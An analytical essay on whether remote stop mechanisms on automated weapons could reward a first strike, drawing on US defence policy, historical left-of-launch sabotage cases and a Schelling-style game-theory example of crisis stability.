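# Disabling an Opponent's Forces at the Outset of War as an Incentive to Strike First

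## Stop mechanisms, first strikes and crisis stability

Modern armed forces rely on software to steer, aim and coordinate their weapons, so software could in principle also stop those weapons. A state that could stop its opponent's weapons in the first minutes of a war might do better by attacking first than by waiting. Strategists have studied such incentives since the early Cold War, mostly for nuclear missiles. Automated conventional weapons raise the question in a new form because their owners have good reason to fit them with stop mechanisms, which are devices or software that make a weapon stop operating on command or when a set condition is met. An opponent who learned to trigger this safety feature could use it to disable the weapons as part of an attack.

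Suppose two rival states, A and B, both claim an island between them. Each has a largely automated force of several thousand drones, uncrewed boats and missile launchers, which find and attack targets without an operator choosing each one. Each government can halt its own force with a single coded order. The halt channel is the communication path and the authority by which that order reaches the machines. In a crisis, both forces deploy around the island. Neither government wants a war, but each thinks one may come within days and suspects the other has spent years studying its halt channel.

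No state is known to field a force like this today, though at least one is organizing for something in that direction. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The plan covers unmanned systems in general, including drones that humans pilot remotely, so the command could meet its deadline and still be some way from the force in the scenario.

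### Why a military wants to stop its own weapons

The most obvious reason to have a stop mechanism is malfunction. Software that works well in trials may behave differently when it encounters an opponent's software, and rivals cannot test that interaction together. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) illustrates the problem with civilian cases. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million, and one of the sellers had to intervene. During the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part, circuit breakers suspended trading and kept the fall from spreading. A stock exchange has an authority that can halt all traders, but states have no such authority above them, so in the island crisis A can halt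 only its own machines.

A weapon can also attack the wrong thing while working as designed. Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms facing each other at close range in a crisis, where the control software mistakes sun glint for a rocket flame and fires back within a split second. Cold War early-warning systems produced comparable false alarms, but a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and people used that time to check. A stop order cannot prevent the first mistaken shots, but it might prevent many later ones.

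Stop mechanisms also matter for ending a war, or a round of it. When governments agree on a ceasefire, commanders of crewed forces can tell their people to stop, but a drone keeps searching for targets until a signal or a timer halts it. Civilian control also depends on being able to send that signal, because a government that cannot call off its own weapons leaves the decision about how far to fight to whoever programmed them.

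### What current policy requires

US policy already requires some ability to stop autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2023), defines these as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. The department's "governable" principle for AI also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior.

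These rules do not require the coded order in the scenario. A drone that shuts itself down after two hours could meet the time limit without a radio link. The department does not specify how far away an operator must be able to deactivate a weapon, or how many weapons one order should cover. It has a category of "operator-supervised" weapons, which let people stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to be in that category.

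The department requires designers to match anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity to the harm that could follow if unauthorized parties interfered with the system. The directive's definition of "failure" covers enemy cyberattack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals), so if B froze A's drones with a forged order, that would count as a failure by American standards. But the department worries mainly about unintended attacks, and rather less about weapons that fail to fire when needed. It explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

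That balance may be shifting. In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one the department has published. The memorandum also makes two demands that bear on stop mechanisms. Military AI must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Together, these demands describe a stop mechanism that only its owner can use, and it is an open question whether engineers can build one that works reliably in wartime.

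The nearest international equivalent is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States developed and states unveiled in The Hague in February 2023. The endorsing states hold that militaries should guard against failures in their AI, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behavior. Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon advisers, explain in a commentary of the same title that the declaration is not legally binding and that this provision applies to all military AI, including software unrelated to weapons. Steene helped develop the declaration. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023; Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts the number at sixty.

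Steene and Jenks give one example of such a safeguard, AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems on space-launch vehicles, which react faster than a person could. These systems act on readings from their own sensors and need no outside message, so an opponent cannot trigger them by forging one, although false sensor readings might still set them off. The declaration's endorsers asked for tests of the security of military AI in general, but they did not address the case of an opponent who triggers the deactivation.

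### The vocabulary of striking first

Most of the terms below come from nuclear strategy. Each case in the right-hand column comes from the island crisis and falls just outside the meaning of the term beside it.

| Term | Meaning | A case just outside |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | An opening attack meant to prevent or sharply limit the victim's ability to hit back; it need not be nuclear | A lands troops on the island by surprise but leaves B's force intact |
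| Preemption | Attacking in the belief that the other side is about to attack | A fires on B's launchers after they have opened fire |
| Preventive war | A war that a state starts to forestall a more distant threat | A attacks to get the island's gas field, although B is growing no stronger |
| Counterforce | Attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems, not on cities or industry | A bombs the factory that builds B's drones |
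| Second-strike capability | The ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike | B can retaliate only if it launches on warning, before A's attack arrives |
| Crisis stability | A condition in which neither side gains from attacking first, even when war looks likely | A and B live in peace because they have no quarrel, although whichever struck first would win |

Crisis stability is the central concept here. In a 1985 definition that Altmann and Sauer quote, the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, called weapons destabilizing if in a crisis they would add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack, and above all to attack quickly, before anyone has had time to gather reliable information. The idea applies readily to conventional forces. The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe included a version of it in the preamble, committing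 themselves to eliminating the capability for surprise attack. Crisis stability prevents wars that neither side wants but that start because each fears going second. Horowitz points out that two states in a stable relationship may still go to war if one of them chooses to because its core interests are at stake.

Analysts express this pressure as a first-strike incentive, which is how much better a state expects to do by attacking first than by waiting. The island crisis is stable, even if the two governments are very angry, when this incentive is zero or negative for both A and B.

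Disabling a force stops it temporarily but leaves the hardware intact, while destroying it eliminates the hardware permanently. A forged stop order halts a weapon by passing its checks as a genuine command. Jamming blocks real signals, and the weapon then does whatever its programmers prescribed for lost contact.

The value of disabling an opponent's forces depends on what the attacker can do before they recover. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, considers a hypothetical cyber "kill switch" that would permanently shut down an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems by which leaders receive warning and send orders to nuclear forces. He finds the idea fanciful because people with enough time will find some way to launch without electronics, so an attacker would get at most a "pause button". A pause would still give the attacker longer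 to destroy weapons on the ground, and would make the retaliation less coordinated and so easier to intercept. Acton is writing about nuclear forces with officers at every level. An automated conventional force has fewer people close to the weapons who could improvise a workaround, so the pause might last longer. It would also matter less, in that B would stand to lose an island and a fleet rather than its nuclear deterrent.

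### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that stop mechanisms could reward a first strike runs as follows.

1. Automated forces can be stopped remotely.
2. An opponent may be able to trigger or imitate the stop.
3. Doing so at the outset of a war yields a large advantage.
4. Each side, knowing this, fears waiting.
5. States respond by removing the mechanism, at a cost in control.

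Each premise can fail separately, and the argument breaks at a different place depending on which one does.

Some weapons have no communications link, so they cannot be stopped remotely. Altmann and Sauer observe that the lack of a link strongly protects a weapon against disruption or hijacking and removes the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response. If A built its whole force this way, B could not send it forged orders, but A would also be unable to stop it remotely.

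Even where a link exists, an opponent still has to break into it. Acton reports that technical experts broadly agree that perfect network security is impossible, but he also explains why a vulnerable network can be hard to attack. The attacker must usually tailor sophisticated malware to each target and cannot properly test it beforehand. The malware also stops working once the defender discovers it and repairs the flaw. Specialists disagree about how vulnerable Russia's forces are. Three Russian experts, one of them a former general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, judged that their country's nuclear command systems were probably not vulnerable because they were so isolated and well protected. At about the same time, another influential Russian scholar warned that cyber weapons could paralyze the entire system. There is too little public evidence about sabotage of missiles before launch to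 resolve the disagreement.

Even if B can halt A's force, the advantage may be small. Acton expects every nuclear-armed state to run several command systems with some redundancy, so an attack would delay some weapons longer than others. The same would hold for a conventional force whose units did not all depend on one halt channel. If B stops everything A has for 40 minutes and has missiles ready to hit the stationary launchers, B has probably won the island. If A also keeps crewed ships nearby, B has started a war and gained only a head start. The size of the head start that would justify the risk depends on how likely war was anyway, and game theorists can express this relationship as a formula.

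Fear of waiting is the premise that depends least on the facts, because a government can fear an attack that its opponent is unable to carry out. Acton argues that the risk of escalation depends on whether the potential target believes a disarming attack might work. Cyberattacks make this belief hard to dispel. A state might discover that its weapons no longer respond only when it tries to use them, so seeing no sign of an attack is not reassuring. In a crisis, operators may also blame an ordinary fault on the enemy. In the scenario, A could therefore feel pressure to strike even if B had never come close to gaining access to A's halt channel.

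Governments will not necessarily be this nervous. Horowitz argues that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. He grants that it is too early to test this empirically. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on emerging technologies, are more pessimistic about the short and medium term. They think that non-nuclear means of paralyzing a retaliatory strike may create incentives for preemption, partly because an attacker might bet that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. They also grant that good cybersecurity could make a crisis more stable by keeping leaders in contact with their forces. These arguments concern nuclear arsenals, and for A and B the closest conventional counterpart to a second-strike capability would be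 a part of the force that a stop order cannot reach.

The last premise is a prediction about what frightened states do in peacetime, and Acton makes a similar prediction about nuclear weapons. States that fear hacking could remove permissive action links, the coded locks that block unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, in case an opponent subverts them to block authorized use as well. They could also turn to predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use weapons without a fresh order. Both steps make it harder for an opponent to block authorized use, but they also make inadvertent or unauthorized use more likely. The parallel with a stop mechanism is close but not exact, because the lock prevents a weapon from being used, while a stop mechanism halts one already operating.

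Horowitz gives the main reasons to doubt the prediction. Militaries want systems that work, and a system with large safety flaws does not. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. A state that feared forgery could keep the stop order and spend its money on better authentication, though some states have declined to fit stop mechanisms to certain missiles. Competition, however, makes the prediction more plausible. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but he conceded, in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. If B fielded drones that no order could recall, A's generals would have an argument for doing the same. If A then did so, neither government could stop the next exchange that sun glint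 set off over the island.

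## Left-of-launch attacks and what is known of them

"Left of launch" describes action against a missile or other weapon before its owner fires it, by cyber, electronic or physical means. The term comes from missile defense, where military planners picture an attack as a timeline running from left to right. Most of the evidence on such action concerns ballistic missiles, many built to carry nuclear warheads. That evidence is still the closest thing to a record of states trying to do what B might do to A's drones.

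An attack is left-of-launch if the attacker acts before the missile is launched, even if the missile fails later. If B's agents slip a faulty valve into one of A's missiles and the engine bursts ten seconds after ignition, that is left-of-launch sabotage. Burning a hole in the same missile with a laser ten seconds after ignition would be boost-phase defense, which is hitting a missile while its engines are still firing. Some people use "left-of-launch" more loosely to include electronic attacks at the moment of liftoff.

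Left-of-launch attacks can also take place after a war has begun. Weiss (2014), in *Seeing 2020*, recalls Operation Crossbow, the British and American bombing campaign against Germany's V-1 and V-2 missile forces, which began in December 1943, more than four years into the Second World War. Such methods increase the incentive to strike first only if they work better at the start of a war, while the opponent's missiles are still on the ground and the crews are not expecting an attack.

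### Four ways to stop a weapon before it fires

An attacker can sabotage an opponent's missiles years before a war by planting defects in their parts through the supply chain. In a New York Times investigation that the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), David Sanger and William Broad reported that President George W. Bush accelerated programs to plant defects in the parts North Korea bought for its missiles. A defective part might fail in a test, in storage or not at all, so unless the attacker can trigger the fault on command, this kind of sabotage is better suited to slowing a weapons program than to opening a war.

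Intrusion into command systems gives the attacker more control over timing. According to The Washington Times (2025), Pentagon research in about 2014 included weapons that would disable launch controls once launch preparations had begun, or send malicious commands that made missiles explode on their launchers. A forged stop order would be a similar kind of attack, although it would leave the drones intact.

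Electronic attack is used mostly in the last minutes before launch. The attacker jams the sensors and radio links that the launch crew needs, which does not require breaking into a computer. The effect usually ends when the jamming stops, and it may fade sooner because opponents adapt.

Physical strikes are the oldest method and the only one of the four that reliably removes the weapon permanently. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Washington Times that tracking and destroying launchers, command infrastructure and sensors was the most obvious way to defeat a missile before launch, but that distance and the risk of escalation make it difficult. Jamming can help these strikes even if it lasts only until the bombers arrive.

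### Why the work starts in peacetime

Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, describe what an attacker needs to do to sabotage a missile's guidance software. The attacker must know which software the missile uses, understand it well enough to write code that works inside it, and reach it either directly or before technicians load it into the missile. The planted code must then escape notice. No attacker does all this in the week between the start of a crisis and the first shot. Jamming and bombing need less preparation, but the attacker must still learn which frequencies to jam and find the launchers to bomb.

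Planting code years before a crisis blurs the distinction between preemption and preventive war. If B wants the option of stopping A's missiles in a crisis in 2031, its engineers may need to plant the code in 2027, when A is not planning an attack. Triggering the code could still be preemptive, but planting it looks more like prevention, since B is acting against a distant threat. If A finds the code, it cannot know which use B had in mind.

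A might be unable to tell an attack from espionage. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that states have reason to penetrate an opponent's NC3 for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. The same foothold could serve both purposes. He also stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to such systems and control them covertly, so presumably many attempts get no further than reconnaissance.

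### US policy from Vision 2020 to Golden Dome

On 5 December 2013 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed *Joint Integrated Air and Missile Defense: Vision 2020*. Weiss describes it as a break with the habit of equating missile defense with interceptors. Dempsey wanted US forces to deter an attack if they could, and otherwise to prevent it by "killing the archer" before having to shoot down his arrows. American doctrine had listed "attack operations", which included striking launchers, among the four pillars of missile defense since 1996. Dempsey's special focus on non-kinetic capabilities (cyberattack, electronic attack and directed energy such as lasers) was newer. Weiss thought these could turn an enemy's technical sophistication into a vulnerability at much lower cost. He also warned that offensive operations could not completely eliminate a sophisticated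 threat, and that passive defenses and interceptors would have to deal with the rest.

Concern about cost drove much of the later interest in left-of-launch capabilities. In 2014 the heads of the Navy and the Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Ray Odierno, warned the secretary of defense that missile defense spending was "unsustainable" and asked for cheaper left-of-launch capabilities. Two years later Admiral William Gortney, who led US Northern Command, told Congress that the country needed to be able to defeat ballistic missiles before launch as well as in the boost phase.

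President Trump turned these requests into an instruction in Executive Order 14186 of 27 January 2025 (Federal Register, *The Iron Dome for America*, 2025), which gave the secretary of defense 60 days to plan a missile shield for the United States. The plan had to include "capabilities to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase", and non-kinetic capabilities to support the interceptors. Earlier policy had aimed homeland defense at "rogue" states and accidental launches. Trump extended it to "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, which in practice means Russia and China. In the same order, he promised to guarantee America's second-strike capability.

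The administration soon renamed the project Golden Dome. Officials openly say that it has a pre-launch component but disclose very little about it. General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, said in September 2025 that he wanted to push engagements "to the left, and eventually left of launch", using better-integrated sensors and more sophisticated cyberattacks. Lieutenant General Sean Farrell of Special Operations Command said that commandos were also working on the problem. According to The Washington Times, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, answered only "Can't talk about it" when asked how the system would stop missiles before launch.

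The Washington Times (2026), reporting on a Senate hearing that April, listed cyberattacks among Golden Dome's planned means, along with interceptors and lasers. Guetlein put the projected cost at $185 billion and aimed to field the first elements by mid-2028. Harrison expects pre-launch attack to be part of the design but says how large a part is still unknown.

Geography may also limit left-of-launch attacks. At *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a panel discussion held by the Washington think tank CSIS, the former Pentagon official Melissa Dalton pointed out that left-of-launch options depend on bases, overflight rights and relationships that allies provide. She asked whether the administration's shift in attention toward the Western Hemisphere would leave the United States less able to stop threats abroad. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation told The Washington Times that mobile missiles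 give warning when they leave their garrisons, whereas solid-fuel missiles in silos, including the more than 350 silos in China's new fields, give much less before launch.

### What happened when states tried it

The best-documented case of disabling an opponent's systems at the outset of a war is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network that belonged to the American company Viasat and whose users included the Ukrainian military. On 24 February 2022, at about the hour Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, hackers knocked out tens of thousands of the network's modems. According to Viasat, the intruders entered the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, then sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Many modems never came back online, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements over the following weeks. The United States, Britain and the European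 Union blamed Russia for the attack in May 2022.

The modems accepted the harmful commands because they arrived through the proper management system, which closely resembles how a forged stop order would work. The military effect was modest. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later explained that the armed forces had used the satellite link mainly as a backup. Russia failed to take Kyiv even though it had disabled a large number of devices for weeks.

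The evidence is also good for physical attacks on launchers. During its war with Iran in June 2025, Israel released videos of its aircraft destroying mobile missile launchers before Iranian crews could fire them. The Washington Times, citing an Israeli think tank, reported that Israeli agents had also carried out sabotage inside Iran and "neutralized" key missile technicians. But Iran still fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war, so the attack reduced the retaliation without preventing it. Israel also chose which videos to release, so they are poor evidence of how many launchers it missed.

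Two American operations in 2026 reportedly opened with cyber and space measures, though the public evidence consists mostly of what officials chose to say. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that was over within hours. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft, and Trump credited American "expertise" with turning off most of the city's lights. Ground fire still hit one helicopter. American aircraft also bombed air defenses that night, so it is hard to say what the cyber and space measures contributed.

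When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Caine again said that Cyber Command and Space Command had acted first, this time to hamper Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at Gulf states hosting American forces the same day. If Iranian commanders lost contact with their missile units, the disruption was too brief or affected too few units to prevent these launches.

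In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. Syrian air defenses failed to stop them, and it is still uncertain how Israel got past them. Press accounts soon claimed that Israel had blinded Syria's radar network for the duration of the raid. The explanations included ordinary jamming, an intrusion into the network, and a hidden "kill switch" in the radars' microchips. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but has not confirmed which of these methods it used, if any. Whatever Israel did had to work for only part of one night, against a single target, and no war followed. A state trying to disarm an opponent would need to disable its defenses for much longer.

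Canopy Wing was an American project of the 1980s to exploit weaknesses in the high-frequency radio links through which the Soviet General Staff commanded its forces. According to documents that an American source passed to East German intelligence, the planners considered jamming those links and inserting false messages. The idea of forging an opponent's orders at the outset of a war is therefore at least 40 years old. The project never led to an attack, and because the documents reached the Warsaw Pact, Soviet engineers had a chance to fix the weaknesses. The episode is good evidence of what the United States wanted to do, but it offers little evidence that the plan would have worked.

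### The dispute over North Korea's missile tests

The most famous left-of-launch campaign has the weakest evidence of effect. Sanger and Broad reported that President Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile program, hoping to sabotage test launches in their opening seconds. He had concluded that traditional missile defense could not protect the continental United States, despite some $300 billion of spending since the Eisenhower era. Interceptors had failed in 56 percent of their flight tests, even under near-perfect conditions.

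North Korean rockets then began to explode and veer off course. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in 88 percent of its tests. The two reporters acknowledged that accidents must have caused some of the failures, but wrote that "by most accounts" the American program had made matters worse. The program's advocates believed it had delayed a North Korean intercontinental missile by several years.

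Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, used a colleague's database of every North Korean launch in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (2017). He found that 51 of the 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014 had succeeded, or about 77 percent. Of the 15 failures, 12 involved four systems that North Korea had never tested before, including five failures of the Musudan. The older Scud and Nodong missiles, which North Korea planned to use against American forces in South Korea and Japan, worked well. New rockets often fail without sabotage. According to Lewis, nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone failed, and it later became reliable enough to carry an astronaut.

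Lewis also asked why Iran's missiles were not crashing too if the United States could hack North Korea's, since Iran and North Korea cooperated closely on missile development.

Schiller and Hayes disputed the claim on engineering grounds. A Scud's guidance system is mechanical and derived from the German V-2's, so it has no software to corrupt. If the Musudan was based on a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s, as many analysts believed, its guidance was probably mechanical too. Even a modern system would have had no internet connection, and Schiller and Hayes doubted that the United States knew what code it ran.

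Lewis's count shows that hackers were not bringing down North Korean missiles in general. It doesn't rule out interference with the Musudan, because sabotage and ordinary development problems would both produce failures concentrated in new designs. Schiller and Hayes make a strong case against hacked guidance software, but a mechanical missile can still contain a defective part, and their case against that kind of sabotage is weaker, resting on a judgment that the odds were low. North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, four months after the Times published its story, so any delay caused by American sabotage had ended by then.

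The tests are also a poor guide to war. In a test, a state launches one missile at a time, often from a site that satellites watch. In a war, North Korea would fire many missiles from mobile launchers all over the country, mostly older models that had kept working throughout the campaign. Mechanical guidance made those missiles harder to hack. A's drones would lack that protection because they use software to find their own targets.

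### Access without disabling

It is easier to show that an attacker got inside an opponent's systems than that it stopped the opponent's weapons. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from late November, cites people familiar with the matter who said the Air Force had discovered an intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that collates air defense radar and other feeds from across North America and one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. According to one source, the hackers exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the whole platform.

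The intruders had serious access to systems on which a war effort would depend, but no one has reported that they stopped a weapon or tried to. The source said they could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts, but it was unclear whether they had. Reuters could not establish who they were or whether they had taken any data. The disruption that the sources described came after the intrusion was discovered. The Air Force paused the transfer of more applications to the platform, some users lost administrator rights, and staff could not install updates just as a new batch of serious software flaws had come to light. A victim's own precautions can evidently slow its forces a little, even if the intruder does nothing further.

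Three years earlier, Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100 per cent success rate" against attempts to break in. A government given such assurances about its halt channel has some reason to discount them.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of spending three years trying to break into the National Time Service Center, which supplies precise time to Chinese military systems among many others. Analysts who spoke to The Washington Times saw the alleged operation as a clue to left-of-launch work, since missiles need accurate timing to navigate. The NSA declined to comment. The link to missiles is speculation, and an agency that only wanted to collect intelligence might have chosen the same target.

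### Whether such attacks make war safer

Advocates argue that stopping a missile before launch saves the people it would have killed, and that doing so with a cyberattack also spares the launch crew. They also point to the cost of interception. "Hitting bullets with bullets will always be more expensive than just firing bullets," Weiss wrote. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, presents left-of-launch attack as a way to deal with an opponent that has more missiles than the defender has interceptors.

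Recent estimates for Golden Dome strengthen the argument for disabling missiles before launch. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026) cites a calculation by Harrison that stopping a salvo of ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles in the boost phase would take 40,000 interceptors in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Disabling ten launchers on the ground looks cheap by comparison. It also looks feasible, while disabling several hundred does not, which is why advocates so often choose North Korea as their example. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, said that disrupting North Korea's tests would be "a pretty effective way" to stop its intercontinental missile program.

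The savings are less certain than they appear. A defender who can't be sure that the sabotage will work has to buy the interceptors anyway, and Patrycja Bazylczyk of the CSIS Missile Defense Project likewise describes pre-launch attack as working in tandem with active defenses. The attack also has to succeed to save lives. If it fails, or stops only half the missiles, the attacker may have started the war it hoped to limit.

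Critics mostly accept that left-of-launch tools could be useful against a small arsenal, but they object that larger powers cannot tell whom the tools are for. A method that stops North Korean missiles might also stop some of the Russian or Chinese missiles that those governments need for retaliation. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi report that Golden Dome already feeds fears of an American first strike, and that talk of left-of-launch attack reinforces them. A pre-launch weapon is most useful to its owner in a first strike, whereas an interceptor is used only after the other side fires. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that cyber operations usually do little on their own to encourage aggression, but that operations against nuclear weapons and their command systems in a crisis can undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

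Sanger and Broad cite experts who warned that once the United States had used cyberweapons against North Korea's launch systems, Russia and China might feel free to target American missiles in the same way. Some strategists wanted to put all nuclear systems off limits to cyberattack to avoid tempting anyone into a first strike.

Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told the Senate in April 2026 that strategic stability "cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation", and that Russia and China build missile defenses while objecting to American ones. He has a point about the double standard, but he was arguing for missile defense, and his argument does not fully apply to attacks on missiles that are still on the ground.

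In the CSIS discussion, Dalton answered that the United States should be clear about its intentions, in public or in private, and use Golden Dome to open talks on managing crises. That is sensible advice for interceptors, which other governments can count, but it is harder to follow for a cyber capability that works only while it stays secret. Other governments will guess at what the capability can do, and they may overestimate it. According to Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, prominent Chinese experts sincerely argued in 2016 and 2017 that an American missile defense system in South Korea could tell the warheads on Chinese intercontinental missiles from the decoys. Analysts who drew that conclusion about a system they could see will probably also make high estimates of one that its own director won't discuss.

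## When the power to disable an opponent makes striking first pay

A government that believes its rival could disable its forces may decide that waiting is too dangerous, even if the rival has no wish to attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) illustrates the problem with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may have the same worry.

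Schelling first analyzed this predicament in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He asked whether a modest temptation on each side to strike first could grow into a war through a chain of reasoning that ends "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling began by multiplying an endless series of probabilities, starting with the chance that the opponent wants to attack and the chance that the opponent thinks his rival wants to attack. He gave this up because nothing connects the terms, so people have to guess each one separately and soon run out of time or stamina.

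He then tried a game in which each side has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, a mistake or an accidental launch. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking senselessly, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 80 percent each, both attack, although both would gain from an enforceable promise to hold back. The threshold is 50 percent. If even one side's chance is above it, the opponent attacks in self-defense, and the first side, foreseeing this, chooses to attack as well.

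Schelling was looking for a way that each side's worry about the other's worry could multiply the danger of war. He found instead that this worry adds nothing to the danger below a threshold, and that war is certain above it. He got the same result when the players moved in turn, except that the risk accumulates over the turns. If the chance of a senseless attack is 2 percent a day, the cumulative chance passes 50 percent over 35 days. Players who expect the crisis to last that long have no reason to wait it out, so whoever has the first turn attacks at once.

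In his model of warning systems, each side's fear does increase the other's. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. When A becomes more afraid of a surprise attack, it sensibly demands less evidence before firing back, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. B sees that A has become more dangerous and will usually adjust its own system the same way. These adjustments may level off or keep escalating, depending on the values in the model. Even if they level off, both sides face a higher risk of war than if both had kept less sensitive systems.

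Worryingly, this version fits automated forces well. Suppose 200 of A's drones stop communicating during the island crisis. A's software, or a duty officer with a minute to decide, must treat the silence either as a fault or as the start of B's attack. B's planners will know that the more A fears a forged stop order, the fewer silent drones it will take to provoke a response.

### A worked example

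Schelling's main game holds the value of a surprise attack constant, but a disabling capability would change it. A small example shows how much difference this makes.

Peace is worth 5 each to governments A and B. A war between intact forces is worth −10 to each. A strike disables the opponent's force with probability q. If it succeeds, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets −20. If it fails, the two sides fight an ordinary war and each gets −10. Each also gets −10 if both strike at the same moment. The figures are arbitrary, except that even a successful strike must be worth slightly less than peace, so that neither government wants war for its own sake.

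A's expected payoffs are then as follows, and B's mirror them.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5 | −10 − 10q |
| A strikes | 14q − 10 | −10 |

Let r be the chance that A assigns to an attack by B. Striking is worth −10r + (1 − r)(14q − 10) to A, and waiting is worth 5(1 − r) − r(10 + 10q). Setting the two equal gives the level of fear above which A does better by striking:

r* = (15 − 14q) / (15 − 4q)

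Schelling gives a general rule in a footnote that makes the formula easier to understand. A should compare what it loses by attacking an opponent who would have waited with what it loses by waiting for one who attacks. In this example the losses are 15 − 14q and 10q, and r* is the first divided by their sum.

| q | Cost of striking needlessly | Cost of waiting wrongly | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 2 | 0.86 |
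| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 9 | 0.21 |

With an unreliable exploit, A would have to be almost sure that B was about to attack to justify striking first, but with a very good one, a chance of about one in five is enough. The threshold falls quickly because a higher q reduces what A loses by striking needlessly and increases what it loses by waiting when B is about to attack. Even if the strike were certain to work, r* would be 1/11, or about 0.09, because peace would still be better for A than victory.

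The table gives both sides the same q, but A's loss from striking needlessly depends on how well A can disable B, while its loss from waiting depends on how well B can disable A. Suppose A can't disable B but thinks B could disable A nine times in ten. A's losses are then 15 and 9, and its threshold is 0.625. B's threshold is 1, since it loses nothing by letting A go first. So a capability on one side gives the *other* side a reason to preempt, though a much weaker one than if both had it. That reason depends on the potential victim's estimate of the capability, as in Acton's account of nuclear forces.

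The example gives each side −10 if both strike, which assumes that A's attack fully protects A from being disabled. That is reasonable for missiles that B would otherwise destroy in their shelters, but less so for drones that a forged order could stop in midair. An exploit that works equally well before and after the victim attacks gives the victim less reason to strike first. If striking first spared A only half of the extra loss, the threshold at q = 0.9 would rise from 0.21 to 0.35.

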